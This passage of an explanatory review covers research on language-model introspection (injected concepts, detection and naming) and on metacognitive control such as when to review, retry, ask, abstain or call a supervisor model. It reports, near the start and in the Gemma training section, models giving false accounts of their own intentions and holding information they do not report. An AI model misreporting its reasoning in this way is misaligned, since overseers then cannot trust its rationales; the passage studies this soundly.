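In another experiment, closer to the problem of rationales, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. But if he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of what it had meant therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, and altering that activity could make the account false.

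### Rival explanations for the detections

Researchers measured false alarms without an injection, so the lack of them doesn't rule out that an injection makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The injection raised the probability of "yes" just as much for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and this increase fully explained the apparent detections. Larger models may not have this problem, according to the paper.

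*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two much larger open models with 821 concepts. At the best location, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 such trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%. At one setting, the injection also led Qwen to say 29% of the time that it could feel its hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the locations Lederman and Mahowald consider reliable, these rates were lower than the rate for the actual question about injected thoughts, so a bias towards "yes" explains some of the effect but not all.

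The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen succeeded at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%, and three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in the later layers. So many of the correct names probably came from the injection making the model more likely to talk about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

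Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models sense anything specifically internal. They added trials that left the model's activity unaltered but used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported injected thoughts in these trials. Both still failed to distinguish injection from prompting when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. A general sense that something is odd would explain both results. Singh and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a model could be aware of an internal state without knowing where it came from.

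Researchers also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own internal activity. Simple programs that saw only the input words, before the model had processed them, predicted the labels about as well as the models did, or better, so the models could have succeeded without access to their internal states.

The best evidence for a real mechanism comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026). The paper traced Gemma 3 27B's detection of an injected concept to early components that respond to the injection and switch off later components that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept relied on largely different parts of the model. In some cases, two opposite patterns of activity both triggered detection, which a simple push towards "yes" along one direction can't explain.

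Training also affected what the models reported. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The finished model raised no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections. When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, with a false alarm rate of 7.3%. So a model that reports no injection may still have information about one but have learned not to report it.

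To give a faithful rationale, a model must identify what influenced its answer as well as detect that something did. If the mayor's announcement influenced the recommendation to open the bridge, a model that noticed only "something unusual" would be of little help to the engineers. The models in these experiments did worst at identifying the injected concept. Such a concept is also much simpler than a reason, and none of these experiments tested whether a model can tell which of several facts in a file decided its answer. Until one does, the engineers can learn more by removing the opening date and running the file again than by asking the model whether the date mattered.

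## Deciding when to pause, ask or try another approach

Checking an answer takes time and money, and it can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a model needs a way to decide which answers to check. The model could deliver its answer, review it, think for longer, start again, restate the problem, look something up, ask the user, or decline to answer. This choice is a matter of control, and it depends on monitoring, because the model should intervene only when its work is probably going badly.

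### When a review is worth its cost

The formula for the gain from reviewing many answers also works for a single answer. Let c be the probability that the answer is right, and let r and b be the fix and spoil rates. A review is worthwhile if

(1 − c)r − cb > k

where k is the cost of the review as a fraction of the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth $10 and a review costs 20 cents, k is 0.02. Solving for c gives a threshold:

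c < (r − k) ÷ (r + b)

With r = 0.30 and b = 0.10, as in the earlier example, the model should review answers it is less than 75% sure of if k is 0, and less than 70% sure of if k is 0.02. Reviews are worth doing more often when they spoil fewer correct answers. If the spoil rate b fell to 0.02 and k stayed at 0.02, the threshold would rise from 70% to 87.5%.

The rule assumes c is calibrated. If a model assigns 65% confidence to answers that are right 85% of the time, it will review all of them, and each review will reduce the number of right answers by 0.04 on average, before counting the effort it takes. The rule also assumes r and b are the same at every level of confidence, but a confident mistake may be harder to fix, because the model is likely to accept the same reasoning when it rereads it.

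The rule also treats all wrong answers as equally bad. A hospital would accept a review that caught heart attacks the first answer had missed, even if it also often changed a correct diagnosis of reflux to a suspected heart attack and so led to some extra tests.

### Where the confidence comes from

A model can state its confidence in words, which takes almost no computation. A program can instead sample several answers and measure how often they agree, but generating those answers uses computation before any review begins. A third option is a probe that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. The probe takes little computation to run, but it requires access to that activity and a set of graded answers for training.

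In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model made its prediction before answering and wrote no chain of thought, so it had no solution to check when estimating whether it could answer correctly. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics kept out of the training data. Some of that improvement may come from using a probe instead of the models' stated confidence.

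Yax and colleagues then examined what the training had taught. They compared the predictions with accuracy, meaning the probability a model gave the right option, and with consistency, which measures how strongly it favoured any one option:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ log of the number of options)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 when a model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it puts all the probability on one. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

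On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). This difference probably arose because the arithmetic test closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered new topics such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence tracked consistency instead. Predictions were also closest to consistency on the individual questions least like the training data.

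So the models learned two signals. One is local and reflects which kinds of question the model tends to get right. The other works on any topic but measures only how firmly the model favours an answer, which can be just as firm when the answer is false. If the hospital's model strongly favours the false claim that a normal early troponin test rules out a heart attack, sampling it ten times will probably produce a diagnosis of reflux ten times, and the probe will probably show high confidence too. The model would then skip the review in the case where it most needs one. Training on graded cases from the same hospital might train it to recognise that it does badly with early blood tests, but this signal would be local and might not help with the next unfamiliar illness. The study covers only small models answering without reasoning, so these results may not carry over to reasoning models.

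Some larger models state their confidence more usefully. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their chance of success before and after attempting each of 100 problems. For each model, they also trained a simple program to combine the two ratings. The table shows results for three of the models. Higher is better for discrimination (AUROC), and lower is better for calibration error.

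| Model | Discrimination, rating after solving | Discrimination, combined | Calibration error, rating after solving | Calibration error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.112 | 0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.737 | 0.834 | 0.528 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.518 | 0.044 |

Only Sonnet passed every test, and the researchers conclude that few models have signals good enough to control their reasoning. This conclusion may be too strict, because Gemini's combined score largely corrected the poor calibration of its raw ratings and separated right answers from wrong ones better than Sonnet's did. Across the nine models, confidence often predicted which problems a model was likely to fail, but it had no consistent relationship with how much reasoning the model wrote.

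A fluent, orderly argument is weak evidence that a model is right. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud with the reasoning of 15 models on the same 30 problems. GPT-4.1 labelled which of 28 elements of reasoning, such as verification or logical coherence, appeared in each. When people got a problem wrong, their average score for coherence fell from 1.81 to 1.02 out of 2, while the models' fell by only 0.18. People also spent more of their reasoning on managing their own thinking when they were wrong (25%, compared with 17% when they were right), and sometimes remarked that they were bad at that type of problem. For models, a lack of checking may be a better warning sign than incoherence, since they devoted 71% less of their reasoning to verifying steps when they got the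 answer wrong.

On problems with no fixed method or single right answer, people paid more attention to their goals and the limits of their knowledge than they did on well-defined problems. Models paid less attention to both and checked their work less. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work on problems where training could reward a verifiable answer. However, people reasoned aloud while models reasoned in writing, and people may leave routine steps unsaid.

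### Thinking longer

The simplest response to doubt is to keep reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in *s1* (2025) with a 32-billion-parameter model. Whenever the model tried to finish before using a set amount of reasoning, their program kept it from stopping and added "Wait". This raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. Cao and colleagues tried the same method with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 difficult questions. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 51.5%, and the average cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.67.

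The method takes no account of confidence, so it prolongs the reasoning behind right answers as well as wrong ones. Researchers call reasoning beyond the useful point overthinking. It wastes computation, and each extra check is another chance to abandon a right answer. If every round of checking fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, accuracy changes like this:

| Starting accuracy | After one round | After two | After three |
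|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.0% | 69.6% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Both rows move towards r ÷ (r + b), or 75%, which is also the threshold for a free review. Real models probably change fewer answers in later rounds, so the harm may be smaller than this.

Stopping early has risks too. DEER, a method that ends a model's reasoning once the model is confident in a trial answer, had mixed results in Dong, Ye and colleagues' *Meta-R1* (2025). On three mathematics benchmarks, it cut a 14-billion-parameter model's output by 18% and raised its average accuracy from 84.0% to 84.9%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it cut output by 22% but lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 82.9%. DEER seems to have removed mostly wasted reasoning from the smaller model, but useful reasoning from the larger one.

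### Starting again or restating the problem

When a model continues its reasoning, its earlier mistakes remain in its context. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite research in which models that committed early to a poor approach lost roughly 20% in accuracy and rarely recovered. They propose that a model judge a problem's difficulty and choose a strategy before it starts writing. Their paper turns psychological theories into algorithms and reports no experiments, but the proposal fits the earlier finding that models struggle to recover from bad reasoning that researchers insert into the chain of thought.

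When a model restarts, it can be shown all, some or none of its earlier work. Cao and colleagues compared these three options on 100 questions. Accuracy was 40% when the model could read all its previous reasoning, 45% when it saw nothing from earlier attempts, and 47% when it saw only its previous answers and its stated doubts about them. This suggests keeping the doubts and discarding the reasoning, but each figure could easily be off by ten points.

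A model that starts again may still choose the same poor approach. Zheng and colleagues proposed step-back prompting in 2023, in which the model first answers a more general question and then uses that answer to solve the original one. For the man with chest pain, the general question might be "How do doctors rule out a heart attack in the first few hours?" The answer should mention that troponin takes time to rise, which the model could overlook if it only asked which harmless cause fits the pain. Zheng and colleagues reported gains of 7 points on physics questions and 11 on chemistry questions with Google's PaLM 2. They used the prompt on every question, so the results don't show when a model should stop and reframe a problem.

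Li and colleagues' analysis of model reasoning gives some support to reframing. Models most often began by working forward from the facts, especially on diagnosis problems, where 45% of their attempts started this way. Successful attempts were more likely to begin by picking out the relevant details. The researchers turned the patterns in successful attempts into guidance for each type of problem and added it to the prompt. For a dilemma, they instructed the model to identify the conflicting positions, propose resolutions, and then work out where each resolution would lead.

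They tested 15 open-weight models on 50 problems of each of 11 types. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the five models with the lowest overall accuracy, the middle five and the top five.

| Models | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 | −7.2 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 | −6.0 |
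| Top five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 | −4.0 |

Guidance lowered the average score on logic problems in all three groups. Among the weaker models, DeepScaleR-1.5B lost 13.1 points overall. Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B lost 22.7 points on well-structured problems but gained 21.3 on ill-structured ones. Li and colleagues think that following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding, so a model that can barely do the task may lose more from the distraction than it gains from the plan. Elenjical and colleagues suspected something similar when their three-phase prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's score on simple maths.

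The large gain on dilemmas may be partly due to the grading method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the guidance and the reference answers for problems with no verifiable answer, and GPT-4.1 graded the models' responses against those references. The guidance could have made the responses more like Claude's without making them wiser. A fairer test would use human judges, or reference answers from a model that did not help write the guidance.

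### Asking, searching and declining

No amount of reviewing can supply a missing fact, so the model sometimes does better to ask for one. Take the nurse's question, from the earlier example, about whether the man's pain gets worse on the stairs. A "no" (68% likely) raises the model's confidence in reflux from 70% to 82%. A "yes" (32% likely) lowers it to 44%, so the model should then decide against reflux, with a 56% chance of being right. Its overall chance of being right is then

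0.68 × 0.82 + 0.32 × 0.56 = 0.74

Asking the nurse raises the chance of a right decision by 0.04. Under the threshold rule, reviewing the same answer with r = 0.30 and b = 0.10 would raise it by only 0.02. Asking first therefore makes sense unless its drawbacks outweigh the extra 0.02.

The question is valuable only because a "yes" would change the decision. If both answers left the model more than 50% confident in reflux, it would decide on reflux either way, and its average chance of being right would stay at 70%. It therefore helps to consider, before searching or asking, which possible answer would change the conclusion. The model can easily look up published guidance on troponin, but only the patient knows when his pain began. Questions also take up the user's time, and people will soon stop answering an assistant that asks about everything.

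If nobody can supply the missing fact, the model may do best to decline. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and declining earns 0. The model should answer only if

c > w ÷ (1 + w)

If a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a right one gains, the confidence threshold for answering is 80%. The threshold drops to 0 when wrong answers lose no points, so even a wild guess is better than admitting ignorance. Many benchmarks and training rewards don't penalize wrong answers. Yax and colleagues cite work that attributes part of models' tendency to invent facts to such incentives.

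*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested how well 20 models recognise when to decline a question. It drew on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details and false premises. Larger models were little better at this, and training models to reason made them worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A plausible explanation is that a model trained only on problems with known answers is never rewarded for declining. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem. Newer models may do better. Any test should also count how often a model declines a question it could have answered.

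### Handing hard problems to a slower solver

Another option is to pass a doubtful problem to a more powerful system. An architecture called SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", does this, borrowing from the psychological distinction between quick intuition and slow deliberation. A fast solver proposes an answer, and a separate metacognitive component decides whether to accept it or call a slow solver. In SOFAI-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2025, the fast solver is an ordinary language model and the slow one is a reasoning model. The metacognitive component gives the fast model feedback for a few rounds and calls the slow model only if that fails. Khandelwal and colleagues reported that the combination often matched or beat the reasoning model alone in much less time. But they tested it on colouring graphs and debugging programs, where software can check a solution reliably.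 Deciding when to switch is much harder in areas without such a check, such as medical diagnosis.

Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025) report worse results for SOFAI-LM in *Knowing When to Critique*. They argue that systems like it examine every answer with the same intensity and therefore change answers that were already sound. On misleading questions, they found that such systems scored lower than a model simply told to think step by step. However, they ran every method on the same underlying model, which would have left SOFAI-LM without a stronger solver to call. They were also promoting a competing method.

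That method, MetaCrit, uses four calls to draft an answer, assess it, criticise it and combine the results. It is meant to change sound answers very little, which could lower the spoil rate. But it makes all four calls for every question, so it can't save computation on easy questions as skipping the review can.

### A supervisor that interrupts

The choice to pause can also come partway through the reasoning. In Meta-R1, a model with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters supervises a reasoning model roughly five to twenty times its size. The supervisor first lists the problem's known information, goal and constraints. It also rates the problem's difficulty, which determines the reasoning strategy and the maximum number of steps.

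While the larger model works, a program counts certain words in each stretch of text. Words such as "let" and "assume" mark derivations, where factual mistakes can occur, while "wait" and "alternatively" mark changes of approach. If the first kind becomes unusually common, the supervisor checks that stretch for calculation errors and contradictions; if the second does, it checks for loops and aimless switching between methods. It also makes a full check if too much text has gone by without one. If the supervisor finds a problem, the program inserts the supervisor's advice into the larger model's chain of thought. At the step limit, the program makes the larger model give its best answer.

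The table shows average results on GSM8K, MATH500 and the 2024 AIME.

| Reasoning model | Supervisor | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | None | 84.0% | 5,691 |
| 14 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 85.7% | 3,831 |
| 14 billion parameters | 3 billion | 87.0% | 3,941 |
| 32 billion parameters | None | 87.4% | 4,588 |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 88.2% | 3,302 |
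| 32 billion parameters | 3 billion | 89.5% | 3,478 |

The 24% to 33% reduction in tokens is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. On the AIME, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 64.4% to 70.0% with the larger supervisor, a difference of fewer than two problems. Soft Thinking, which also needs no training, reached 89.2% with the 32-billion-parameter model using a similar number of tokens.

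Dong and colleagues also removed one stage at a time. Removing either the planning stage or the step limit made the 14-billion-parameter model use about 40% more tokens on GSM8K, with almost the same accuracy. Removing the interruptions slightly reduced token use but lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 94.5%. The interruptions probably correct a few errors, but because they were removed altogether, we can't tell whether their advice was good or whether any interruption would have helped. A useful control would insert a plain "check your last step" at the same points.

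### Judging before and after solving

Cao and colleagues used Sonnet's two confidence ratings to build what they call a metacognitive harness, a simple program that controls when the model tries again. Sonnet rates its chance of success before solving the problem and rates its answer afterward. The program combines these ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or request another attempt, up to a maximum of four. The prompt for each new attempt includes the earlier answers and doubts but not the earlier reasoning. If there is more than one attempt, a separate model call picks one of the answers using all the reasoning but not the confidence ratings.

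The researchers compared the harness with other ways of using extra computation on 1,859 questions from three benchmarks covering expert-level science, programming and images.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Adding "Wait" | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Reward model picks from four attempts | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
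| Language model combines four attempts | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness was the most accurate, but Self-Refine was the cheapest way to gain accuracy. Compared with a single attempt, each additional right answer cost about $4 with Self-Refine, $6 with the harness, $12 with "Wait" and $21 when a language model combined four attempts. Moving from Self-Refine to the harness cost about $7 per additional right answer, so the harness is the better choice of the two only if a right answer is worth more than that. The comparison leaves out an ordinary majority vote, which would have worked on many of these questions.

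Nearly all the gain came from problems where Sonnet had low or medium confidence in its first answer. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on low-confidence problems and from 36% to 55% on medium-confidence ones, but fell from 67% to 64% on high-confidence ones. If Sonnet had fixed 30% of its wrong answers and spoiled 10% of its right ones in that last group, accuracy would have risen by about 3 points. The small loss may be chance, but it fits the suspicion that confident mistakes are harder to fix. Scores on the programming benchmark followed a similar pattern, rising from 55.0% to 74.6% on hard problems and falling slightly from 95.4% to 94.7% on easy ones.

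Confidence ratings helped much less in choosing between attempts at the same problem. Sonnet's ratings varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at one problem. In a test on 100 questions, choosing the highest-rated of four attempts gave 44% accuracy, the same as a single attempt. The harness therefore hides the ratings from the model that makes the final choice.

The researchers also tested whether the confidence ratings were responsible for the gain, by retrying questions at random with the same average number of attempts. On those 100 questions, the harness scored 47.0% and random retrying scored 45.7%, a difference far too small to show whether the ratings were responsible. The ratings did identify which first answers to trust. When the harness stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when it stopped at random.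 Running the random version on all 1,859 questions would show how much of the 8.6-point improvement depends on using the ratings to decide when to retry.
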